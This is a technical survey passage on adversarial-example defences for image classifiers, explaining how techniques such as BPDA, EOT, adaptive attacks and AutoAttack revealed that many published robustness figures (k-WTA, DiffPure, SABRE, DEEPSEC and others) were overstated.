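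With BPDA, the attacker treats the slope of g as 1, which gives the lead a slope of −1, so they raise the pixel in steps of 2. At 102 and 104 the real defence still rounds to 100 and the lead stays at 3. At 106 it rounds to 110, the lead drops to −7 and the prediction is wrong. Running the real layer forwards matters because an attacker who removed the rounding would compute a lead of 103 − 104 = −1 at the second step and stop there, although the real model was still correct. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the layer in both directions worked far less well, or not at all.

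Against thermometer encoding they used a smooth version of the encoding for the backward pass. Accuracy fell to 1% at half the stated budget.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that use fresh randomness on every run. Suppose that four runs on the same image give slopes of +5, −3, +4 and −2 for one pixel. An attacker who looks at one run has an even chance of moving the pixel the wrong way, while the average, +1, gives the right direction. Expectation over transformation (EOT) uses this average at every step:

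$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(x;\,r_k)\;\approx\;\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[f(x;\,r)\big]$$

Here f(x; r) is the model's output when its random choices are r, and r₁ to rₙ are n separate draws. The attacker draws n versions of the defence, averages their gradients, takes one step, and draws again. Ten draws were enough for the neuron-dropping defence. The developers of random resizing and padding had called an attack over many more random patterns "computationally impossible", but EOT needs only a sample of them. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack on this defence as successful only if the model got the image wrong ten times out of ten, so lucky draws do not explain the fall to 0%.

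The third problem, vanishing or exploding gradients, arises when a defence runs a long loop before it classifies. To compute the gradient, an attacker works backwards through the loop and multiplies together one slope per round. The product can be too small or too large to use. A hundred slopes of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred slopes of 1.5 to about 4 × 10¹⁷.

Defense-GAN runs an optimisation loop on each input. Its generator G is a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture of a digit, and the loop searches for the z whose picture is closest to the input. The defence then classifies that picture. An attacker can bypass the loop by reparameterisation, which means writing the image as x = h(z), with h chosen so that the loop leaves h(z) unchanged, and searching over z. For Defense-GAN, h is the generator. Athalye and colleagues found generated digits that looked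 like the originals and fooled the classifier, but the actual defence resisted them because its search is imperfect and changes even pictures that the generator made. They then switched to BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time, making Defense-GAN the one defence of the seven that they broke only partially.

### Thirteen defences with better tests

Researchers had learned from ICLR 2018 what to avoid, and in 2019 Carlini and colleagues published detailed advice on testing defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined whether newer defences were any better. They attacked thirteen defences accepted at three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and weakened all of them.

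Seven of the thirteen have accuracy figures that allow a direct comparison, all on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ changes:

| Defence | Budget | Original figure | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.7% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting output codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| New training loss (Max-Mahalanobis) | 0.031 | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Ensemble trained to disagree | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
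| Blending the input with other images (mixup inference) | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Dropping and restoring pixels (ME-Net), with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| One adversarially trained detector per class | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

The rest include two detectors, which caught none of the new adversarial images, and a defence against changes to a few pixels. Its developers had claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change 55 pixels, but half of the new attacks needed to change fewer than 15, about the same as on an undefended network. The only defence for speech recognition raised the size of the change an attacker needed from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536.

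### k-winners-take-all

Most networks pass the output of each layer through an activation function, usually one that sets negative values to zero. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) replaced this function with one that keeps the k largest values in the layer and sets the rest to zero. In their most robust version, k is a tenth of the number of values in the layer.

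This makes the network's output jump. Suppose a layer has two outputs, 3.01 and 3.00, and k is 1, so only the larger is kept. If the next layer adds the first and subtracts the second, the result is +3.01. If a tiny change to the image swaps the two outputs, the result becomes −3.01. This jump can't be predicted from the slope just before the swap.

Xiao and colleagues designed their defence to make adversarial examples hard to find, even if they still existed. They argued that BPDA could not help an attacker, because they knew of no smooth approximation to the defence's new function and the error of any approximation would build up from layer to layer. On CIFAR-10, the defence raised the lowest accuracy across several attacks from 0% to 13.1% with ordinary training, and from 43.6% to 50.7% with adversarial training.

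They also looked for a known symptom of gradient masking, where black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, and did not find it. But their only black-box attacks transferred adversarial examples made on another network. Tramèr and colleagues point out that such attacks are often weak, because two networks trained from different starting points can differ greatly internally. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also calls the original transfer test weak. The white-box attacks had problems too, because they used only 20 to 40 steps and no restarts.

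Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the model's output for changes of up to 0.1% to an unaltered image. The plot showed a series of plateaus with sudden jumps between them, so a gradient describes only the plateau where it is computed.

So at each step they estimated the average slope over a wider area around the current image, using 20,000 random perturbations about as large as the budget. Averaging smooths out the jumps and leaves the overall trend. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary version and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The attack did not need BPDA, and Xiao and colleagues may well have been right about that method.

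The second figure is worse than it looks, because the same network with a standard activation function and adversarial training had scored 43.6% in the original tests. Adversarial training depends on an attack that finds real adversarial examples. The new function stopped that attack from working too, so the network learned to resist the wrong images.

### Error-correcting output codes

Error-correcting codes make it possible to recover a message after some of its bits have flipped. Verma and Swami, in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, used them for classification by giving each class a codeword, a row of zeros and ones. The defender trains one network for each position in the codeword, and the system picks the class whose codeword is closest to the networks' joint output. If all the codewords differ from each other in at least four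 places, the right class is still closest when one bit is wrong. Each network learns a different task, so an image that fools one should not fool the rest.

Verma and Swami reported accuracy of 57% at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. The second figure should have caused concern, because it is far above the 10% ceiling at that budget. They instead took the steady fall in accuracy as evidence that their defence did not rely on gradient masking. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2019, and the meta-review described its results as "very promising".

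Tramèr and colleagues found the probable cause in the code. Each network's output went through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The program then took a logarithm, applied a softmax, and took another logarithm to get the loss. These steps would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. A sigmoid turns 20 into 0.999999998, which standard 32-bit arithmetic stores as 1. A small change in the input then has no effect on the stored output, so the gradient is zero.

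The attack removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and replaced the cross-entropy loss with one based on the gap between logits. These changes alone reduced accuracy to below 20%. It then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, started five times from different random points, and kept any adversarial example found along the way, even if later steps lost it. This reduced accuracy to below 5%. The attack used only existing techniques, and the defence failed because of how its developers had written the formula.

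### Why the adaptive attacks were too weak

Unlike their predecessors, most of the developers had tried to break their own defences. According to Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, all but three of the thirteen papers included an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of papers with one rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

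Often, though, "adaptive" meant reusing an attack that had broken some earlier defence. This produced a weak test of mixup inference, a randomised defence. To account for the randomness, its developers averaged the finished perturbations of several failed attacks, whereas EOT averages the gradients at each step and so steers the attack while it runs. When Tramèr and colleagues put the defence's blending step inside the attack, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the underlying network scored without the defence.

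The developers' test of the defence with a detector for each class had a subtler fault. An attacker has to fool the classifier and the detector for the class it now predicts. The developers' attack instead raised the scores of the detectors for every incorrect class, so it used some of the allowed perturbation on detectors that did not matter. Tramèr and colleagues call this kind of loss function inconsistent, because an attack can reach its best possible value and still fail.

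Other attacks stopped too early. The ensemble's reported robust accuracy of 48.4% came from a ten-step PGD attack. Tripling the step size cut this to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, with 250 steps to 10%, and with three restarts to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image that the model already gets wrong and works back towards the original, reduced it to 0%. PGD alone had removed more than four-fifths of the claimed robustness, and a check with more steps would have revealed the weakness.

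Carlini also blames incentives. A researcher who has spent six months on a defence gains nothing by breaking it, because conferences rarely publish negative results. Each big conference was receiving fifty to a hundred defence papers, too many for the few reviewers who could judge the tests.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020) asked why they could not turn the failures they had found into a few automatic attacks, and why black-box attacks that query the model would not have been enough. In reply, they pointed to AutoAttack, whose developers had tested it on four of the same defences. It only partly succeeded against two that Tramèr and colleagues had broken completely. This supports using automatic attacks as a first test, followed by adaptive ones.

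### What survived

Adversarial training was the only approach whose published figures held up under new attacks. When Athalye and colleagues attacked defences from ICLR 2018, they could not reduce the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network below 47% on CIFAR-10, which was in line with the original claim. A related method also kept its lower figure of about 15%, measured at half the perturbation budget. The original evaluations of both had used strong many-step attacks.

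The defences that kept some accuracy under attack in 2020 mostly owed it to adversarial training as well. Combining adversarial training with another defence often lowered accuracy. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 30% and ME-Net 32%, while adversarial training alone keeps well over 40%. As with k-winners-take-all, the attack used in training was probably too weak to find the adversarial examples that mattered.

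The 47% is still only an upper limit. Athalye and colleagues add that adversarial training was difficult on ImageNet, and that training against ℓ∞ changes gives little protection under other norms.

### How much the failure rate proves

The individual breaks are reliable. Anyone can check an adversarial example by measuring the change and running the model. Tramèr and colleagues offered their adversarial examples to all thirteen teams before publication, and twelve replied and confirmed the results. In 2018, one team disputed a detail, saying that its image transformations defence might be stronger if the attacker did not know exactly how it patches images together. That may be true, but it assumes a different threat model.

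How well the four studies' results apply to defences in general depends on how each study chose its defences. The 2016 study picked one. The 2017 study took the first papers to appear, which avoids picking easy targets but captures the field at its least mature. The ICLR study is the best guide because it covered every in-scope defence at one conference. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini counts seven defences as broken, two as correct and four as out of scope. The failure rate was therefore seven in nine among the defences tested, and is unknown for the other four.

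In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues deliberately chose thirteen defences that each illustrated a distinct idea. Where they expected two to fail in the same way, they took only one. They state that they did not cherry-pick and that the paper covers every defence they first selected, which rules out dropping the ones that held. They may still have preferred defences that looked breakable when they made the selection, although they expected the one with a detector for each class to survive. If the thirteen had been drawn at random, the failure of all of them would mean that the true failure rate was almost certainly above 79%. Because the selection was not random, the result gives no reliable failure rate, but it does show that acceptance at a top conference did not guarantee that a defence would hold.

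Carlini complains that conference reviewers rejected defences with modest claims and accepted those that promised high accuracy against every attacker. If so, accepted papers would overstate robustness more than defence research as a whole. Another, smaller limit is that Carlini worked on all four studies, but other researchers independently published a very similar attack on one of the thirteen defences.

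"Broken" also covers very different outcomes. The ensemble fell to 0%, while the detectors for each class kept 37%. Tramèr and colleagues set out to test the original evaluations, and they say the ideas behind the defences may have merit. When they removed ME-Net's pixel-dropping step and attacked the bare classifier, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, although it had not been trained on adversarial examples. They called this "quite remarkable", since an ordinary network would fall to zero. Training on damaged and restored images seems to have made the network somewhat more robust, even if the published figure was far too high.

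## Randomised and test-time defences attacked again, 2022 to 2026

Published robustness figures continued to fall sharply when defences were attacked again after 2020. Many of the newer defences clean each image, adjust the network or add noise before classifying. This makes an attacker's gradients slow to compute, noisy or wrong, and researchers often settled for an attack that needed less computation but failed to break the defence.

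### Nine defences that adapt at test time

A test-time defence runs an optimisation loop on every image it receives, changing either the image or values inside the network before the classifier gives its answer. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked nine such defences on CIFAR-10 in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. They also attacked each defence's static model, which is the same classifier without the loop. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 unless the table gives another.

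| What the loop does | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack | Accuracy of the static model | Running time relative to the static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles inner values into a stable state (SODEF) | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Corrects inner values (budget 2/255) | 50% | 5.6% | 0% | 59× |
| Raises the loss for all classes at once | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Raises confidence in the first prediction | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
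| Makes predictions agree on two altered copies | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0% | 518× |
| Makes the image look clean to a second network (ATLD) | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Makes the image look clean to a second network (AID-purifier) | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Restores natural image structure | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Adds noise and removes it (ADP) | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0% | 176× |

Five of the static models were already robust, and the loop improved none of them. It lowered the measured accuracy of four, though some of these losses are only one or two points and could be due to chance. Among the other four defences, only ADP gained much from its loop, and it still fell well short of good adversarially trained models.

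SODEF's developers ran AutoAttack on the static model and gave the resulting images to the full defence. But AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool a model or when the model was already wrong. The static model resisted AutoAttack on over half of the images, so most of the "attacked" images were unaltered. Croce and colleagues instead used the images that raised the static model's loss as far as possible, even if they didn't fool it, and the full defence's accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.2%. The test of the defence that restores image structure had the same flaw.

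The defence that raises a classifier's confidence in its first prediction could not have added real robustness, because it almost never changes the prediction. The higher confidence flattens the loss, which stops gradient attacks. But when Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs only the predicted class, the model's accuracy was 66.6% with or without the defence.

Croce and colleagues had to rebuild one defence from its paper. They trained their own network for the defence that corrects inner values, and it reached only 34.5% against the original type of attack, compared with the claimed 50%. They also ran the image-restoring defence on batches of 50 images instead of 512, which may have weakened it. The defences' developers answered their questions.

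### Adding noise and removing it

Diffusion purification, the basis of DiffPure, became the most prominent test-time defence. A diffusion model is a network that removes noise from images, and it can generate new images by starting from pure noise. The defence adds noise to the input, uses the diffusion model to remove it a little at a time, and classifies the result. The noisy image is

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\eta$$

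where η is random noise and α sets how much of the image remains. In a common setting for CIFAR-10, α is about 0.9, and the noise typically shifts each colour value by about 40 steps out of 255. A perturbation of at most 8 steps should get lost in this noise, while the main shapes survive. More noise would hide the perturbation better but also erase more of the picture.

To compute the exact gradient, an attacker has to work backwards through every denoising step. Each step is a full pass through a large network, and storing the intermediate values takes a lot of memory. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) could fit only 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes, while the defence may use 100 or more.

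The shortcut that needs the least computation is BPDA, which here treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that this is roughly true of blurring and JPEG compression, but that diffusion purifiers make large changes even to clean images. DiffPure's developers used the adjoint method, which saves memory by retracing the denoising path with a numerical solver. The method is exact in theory, but solver errors can make the gradient inaccurate.

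Lee and Kim computed gradients through a shorter version of the process, with fewer and larger denoising steps, when the full one did not fit into memory. They then tested the attacked images on the full defence. This lowered the accuracy of all three diffusion-type purifiers they tried, and of DISCO, which cleans images with another kind of network:

| Defence | Earlier gradient method | Accuracy with it | Accuracy with Lee and Kim's gradients |
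|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.2% | 0% |

The result for ADP almost equals the 33.7% that Croce and colleagues had measured with their own attack.

A weak attack can also hide the harm done by part of a defence. GDMP guides the denoising so that the result stays similar to the input. Under BPDA, its accuracy was about 75% with or without guidance. Under Lee and Kim's attack, it was 38.4% without guidance, 24.1% with the original guidance and 6.9% with guidance based on a different similarity measure. Keeping the result close to the input probably also preserved the perturbation.

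Lee and Kim proposed a defence that repeats purification eight times with increasing noise. Its accuracy was 88.4% under BPDA, 70.5% under AutoAttack, and 55.8% under PGD with EOT, which averages gradients over random draws. They recommend PGD with EOT for testing purification defences. An adversarially trained network of the same size had 63.4% accuracy under AutoAttack.

*DiffAttack* (2023) found that purifiers with a short diffusion process were more vulnerable, and attributed this to gradients that are easier to compute. If that is right, longer processes appeared robust partly because the attack was harder to run on them.

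### Wrong gradients and too few random draws

An attacker can save memory by storing only the image after each denoising step and recomputing everything else when calculating gradients. This technique, checkpointing, gives exact gradients only if the recomputation matches the original run. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found problems in all the earlier implementations. In a widely used library, for example, a rounding difference could make the denoiser run at slightly different time settings during the recomputation.

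The worst case was MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input image only to guide the denoising. This guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker needs the gradient of a gradient, which standard software does not compute by default. The original attack was therefore run without meaningful gradients, and the reported accuracy was 92.67%. With the missing gradients restored, accuracy fell to 25.78% when the defence took a majority vote over 128 purifications, and to 2.73% when a single wrong answer counted as a successful attack.

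The number of random draws matters too, both for averaging gradients during the attack and for checking whether it worked. Most earlier studies checked only one purification. Kassis and colleagues ran AutoAttack with different gradients and scored each image with ten purifications, in two ways:

| Defence and gradient | Accuracy if all ten answers must be right | Accuracy by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
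| DiffPure, no attack | 89.1% | 91.0% |
| DiffPure, BPDA | 32.8% | 72.3% |
| DiffPure, exact | 17.2% | 39.5% |
| GDMP, no attack | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| GDMP, BPDA | 27.7% | 53.5% |
| GDMP, exact | 7.0% | 16.8% |

Under majority vote, replacing BPDA with exact gradients lowered DiffPure's measured robustness by 33 points. With exact gradients, requiring all ten answers to be right instead of a majority lowered it by another 22. A poor gradient with strict scoring gives 32.8%, close to the 39.5% from an exact gradient with majority vote, so a robustness figure means little without the gradient method and the scoring rule.

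The stricter score may count chance errors as successful attacks, as in the DiffAttack result that Du and colleagues rechecked. Kassis and colleagues repeated the ten purifications after each of up to 100 attack steps and stopped at the first error, so each image had up to a thousand chances to be misclassified. A majority vote is less likely to count a chance error as a successful attack.

Wang and colleagues, who developed the DiffHammer attack, thought earlier attacks were weak because they averaged gradients, mixing useful ones from vulnerable purifications with misleading ones from the rest. They designed DiffHammer to concentrate on the vulnerable purifications. Kassis and colleagues disagree. They found that, with exact gradients and majority voting, the ordinary attack did almost as well as DiffHammer against DiffPure (reducing accuracy to 39.5%, compared with DiffHammer's 38.3%)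 and better against GDMP (16.8%, compared with 25.4%). They also found that DiffHammer's published code computed its gradients incorrectly, which suggests that wrong gradients had been a larger problem than averaging.

Several teams have re-measured the robust accuracy of DiffPure, whose developers reported 71.29% with the larger of their two CIFAR-10 classifiers. Lee and Kim measured 51.1% with that classifier, and *ADBM* (2024) reported 45.8% using full gradients. Du and colleagues later measured 42.8%, and Kassis and colleagues measured 48.1% with one purification and 39.5% by majority vote. The test images and scoring rules differ, but all five figures are at least 20 points below the original claim. They are still well above zero, so purification seems to make small ℓ∞ attacks harder.

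### One faulty line in SABRE

SABRE, a defence that filters images before classifying them, appeared in 2024 at IEEE S&P, a leading security conference. Its developers claimed it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11% at ε = 8/255. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced this result to one line of the evaluation code. That line wrapped the filter in BPDA, which replaced its usable gradients with a poor approximation. When Carlini removed the wrapper, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%.

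The developers accepted this result and then released three more versions of the code. Carlini broke each of them with a small change:

| Version | Problem with the gradient | Change to the attack | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Unnecessary BPDA wrapper | Removed the wrapper | 0% accuracy |
| Second | Custom rounding function with a slope in the wrong direction | Added a BPDA wrapper | 0% accuracy |
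| Third | Rounding to eight levels, with a slope of zero | Skipped the rounding while making the attack | 0% accuracy |
| Fourth | Cause unknown | Reversed the direction of each PGD step | 4% accuracy |

For the second version, Carlini had to train the CIFAR-10 network himself because the developers had not supplied theirs. They supplied one with the third version, and its accuracy under attack also fell to 0%. The fourth result is less well confirmed, because the developers did not check the adversarial examples Carlini sent them, despite several requests.

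The developers first said that rounding had always been part of the defence and was too minor to describe in the paper. They then removed it in the fourth version of the code and said that this version matched the original experiments, which contradicted their first statement. The fourth version scored 100% under the original type of PGD attack, whereas the paper had reported 93%.

Readers could have spotted the problem without the code. The paper reported about 93% accuracy at ε = 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image grey. On a speech dataset, accuracy rose from 83.6% without an attack to 95.7% under PGD. The developers replied that SABRE also removes natural noise, and removes more of it from noisier inputs. As for the result at ε = 0.5, they agreed that damaging changes exist in theory but argued that an attack might not find them. That is true, but it means the 93% figure measured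 the attack's failure rather than the model's robustness.

The developers had also used "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each image. They considered attacks designed against SABRE to be outside the paper's scope. Carlini answered that the term has a standard meaning, and that the developers never said in the paper that their robustness claim covered only the attacks they had tried.

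### A defence and an attack that both needed correcting

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, proposed a defence without adversarial training. It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, feeds them together to one network, and takes predictions from several of the network's layers. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions by first subtracting each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits. It then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers from all of that class's scores. Each class is given its third-highest resulting score, to keep one overconfident layer from determining the prediction.

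Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, at ε = 8/255. They also argued for robustness in a more unusual way, by starting from a plain grey image and changing it until the model classified it as a chosen class. The result looked like that class to a person. Adversarially trained models often behave this way, while attacks on ordinary networks tend to produce what looks like noise.

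Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found sharp spikes, mostly due to the random noise. They suspected CrossMax as well, so they replaced it with a simple average, attacked that version, and tried the resulting images on the real defence. Their results with the publicly released training code were:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
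| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the version with an average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Worst case over this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax during the attack, so CrossMax had masked gradients. These tests used 100 images, so the final figures have a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points, but the fall is far too large to be due to chance.

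These are corrected results. The first version of the paper, from November 2024, reported accuracy near zero. Its attack ran in up to 20 rounds, each starting from the image the previous round produced. The code limited the change in each round to 8/255, but measured it from that round's starting image instead of the original. The total change could therefore reach 160/255, as Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. He found a change of about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three.

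Fort reported the bug in December 2024, and the first author agreed the same day. Two days later, Tramèr, the senior author, wrote publicly, "This was an unfortunate mistake, sorry about that." In the corrected paper, Zhang and colleagues thank Fort and warn that attacks need testing too. For the new results, they saved the attacked images and used a separate program to check them against the original images and the defence.

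Before that correction, Fort had measured over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under his own attack, which stayed within the limit. His figure is far below the original 48%, but it does not directly contradict the later 13.6% because he used a stronger network that combines predictions from all 54 layers.

Fort also argued that some successful attacks may not be real failures. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. People mostly agreed with the model's answers, seeing a road instead of a house and a mountain instead of a sea. If a change within the budget alters what an image shows, the model's new answer should not count as an error. But two images and a restricted choice of answers cannot show how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their perturbations had recognisable shapes and others did not.

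### New defences in 2025 and 2026

New designs still fail, as shown by the dummy-class defence that lost half its reported accuracy in 2026, but some developers now test against recent attacks. *TARO* (2026) proposed a new diffusion purifier and tested it with a low-frequency attack by Kassis and colleagues, which spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels and limits them by a measure of visual similarity instead of a norm. In the original tests of that attack, DiffPure and GDMP kept at most 3.1% accuracy, even with majority voting. In the TARO tests, a diffusion purifier similar to DiffPure scored 0%, while TARO remained substantially more robust. This is a much harder test than BPDA, though nobody designed the attack specifically for TARO. The attack's success also does not refute the older ℓ∞ figures, because its changes are not limited by that norm.

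*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* tested its defence mainly with existing attacks. The network contains units that act like coupled oscillators and start from random states. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.63% under the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, with gradients averaged over 20 draws, and 76.10% under PGD with 100 steps, five restarts and five draws. Square Attack, a black-box attack that uses the model's scores but no gradients, did less damage than these white-box attacks, leaving accuracy at 81.81%. The network's developers took this as evidence against gradient masking.

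But in another test, the developers made adversarial images on a separate, ordinary network and tried them on the defence, which classified 70.59% of them correctly. An attacker with full knowledge of the defence can use the same images, so its robust accuracy cannot be much above 70.59%. The developers acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks might lower it further, but still present 76.63% as their main result.

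Robust accuracy also fell to 0.03% when they increased each oscillator from two dimensions to four, although clean accuracy rose. They take this as evidence that robustness depends on a narrow range of oscillator behaviour. Gradient masking in the two-dimensional version could produce the same pattern, and only an attack designed for the oscillators would show which explanation is right.

The comparison with earlier defences also has a problem. The developers list 71.29% for DiffPure and 70.47% for Lee and Kim's defence, and claim an improvement of 5.34 points. Lee and Kim had already used a stronger attack and measured 51.1% for DiffPure and 55.8% for their own defence.

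### The same fault in tests of privacy defences

A model inversion attack uses a trained face classifier to reconstruct what the people in its training data look like. Developers of defences usually test them with one standard attack at fixed settings. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, changed only the attack's loss and its step size, which they made ten times larger. On one face dataset, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier matched to the right person became 1.16 to 6.59 times as large. For NegLS, a defence that suppresses the gradients the attack needs, the share rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. It also rose from 82.3% to 96.9% for an undefended network, so the standard attack had been too weak even without a defence.

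The classifier that scores the reconstructions can also miss leaks. For one adversarially trained network, the standard classifier recognised 43.0% of the reconstructed faces, while an adversarially trained classifier recognised 90.1% of the same faces.

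## One fixed set of attacks run on many defences

Designing an attack for one defence takes time and expertise, and the result is hard to compare with figures for defences that faced other attacks. Running the same attacks on every defence takes less work and makes the figures comparable, as long as the attacks are strong. An early large-scale attempt at this used weak attacks.

### DEEPSEC

In 2019, Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC at IEEE S&P. They wrote their own versions of many published attacks and defences, ran them against each other, and concluded that all the defences were "more or less" effective. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, replied that most of the defences had no robustness against the best attacks then known.

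The main problem was that Ling and colleagues made the attack images on an undefended network and then tested the defended networks on them. They called this a white-box test, but the attacker never used a defended network's gradients or even queried it. Such tests can greatly overstate robustness, as they did for Mądry and colleagues' network.

Several of the attacks also had faulty code. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, DEEPSEC's FGSM fooled a model 30.4% of the time, while Carlini's version fooled the same model 66% of the time. DEEPSEC's PGD succeeded 82.4% of the time, although earlier work had reported 100%. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The paper gave no error bars, and with this much variation, many of the differences it reported between attacks could be due to chance.

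At least one defence was faulty too. For adversarial training, Ling and colleagues mixed unaltered images into the training data, used a small network and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. Their version did worse than an older, weaker form of adversarial training, which contradicted previous work. Carlini examined four attacks and one defence in DEEPSEC and found a significant flaw in each.

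Ling and colleagues also made the mistake of averaging over attacks, which hides the strongest one, and over norms. A score of 60% applied to an unrealistic attacker, who picks an ℓ∞ attack half the time, an ℓ2 attack 45% of the time and an ℓ0 attack (which limits the number of changed values) 5% of the time.

They also calculated each attack's success rate only from its images that had fooled the undefended model. Against adversarial training, one attack succeeded on 39% of 134 images and another on 16.3% of 1,000, so the attack with the higher rate fooled fewer images (about 52, compared with 163).

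On MNIST, an attacker with a budget of 0.6 did worse than one with a budget of 0.2. The larger budget permits every change that the smaller one does, so this result should have been a warning that something was wrong.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a test with no settings for the tester to choose. It runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed to fool the model. A model gets credit only for images on which all four attacks fail, so the score uses the worst case for each image, as in the earlier ten-image example.

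The first two attacks use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Ordinary PGD keeps one step size throughout, and a poor choice can make it fail. APGD starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to move a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other. The program reviews the step size at set checkpoints, which in a run of 100 steps come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size in either of two cases:

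- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

After each halving, the search resumes from the point with the highest loss so far. At ε = 8/255, for example, the step size starts at 16/255. If only 15 of the first 22 steps (68%) raise the loss, the step size drops to 8/255. If 16 of the next 19 steps (84%) raise it, the step size stays at 8/255. The large early steps explore the permitted region, and the smaller later ones search around the best point found.

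APGD also carries over part of its previous move, which is called momentum:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + 0.75\,(z^{k+1}-x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\big)$$

Here z is the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach.

The two APGD attacks differ in their loss. One uses cross-entropy, which a model can defeat simply by having very large logits, as defensive distillation did. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

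$$\text{DLR} = \frac{m - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the highest logit among the wrong classes, m, minus the true class's logit, z_y. The denominator is the highest logit minus the third-highest, counting all classes. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the prediction is correct and becomes positive when it is wrong.

Suppose the true class has a logit of 5 and the others have 3 and 1. The DLR loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. If the developer multiplies every logit by 100, the loss is −200/400, which is still −0.5. Adding the same number to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged. With cross-entropy, multiplying the logits by 100 raises the true class's probability from about 87% to a number that a computer rounds to 1, and the gradient becomes zero. The difference between logits, the alternative to cross-entropy described earlier, does not saturate like this, but it still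 scales with the logits, so extreme rescaling could in principle cause trouble there too.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a published CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy. Its gradients under cross-entropy were almost all zero, and APGD with that loss reduced accuracy only to 79.7%. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes none of the predictions, made ordinary PGD far more effective. APGD with the DLR loss reduced accuracy to 41.2% without rescaling.

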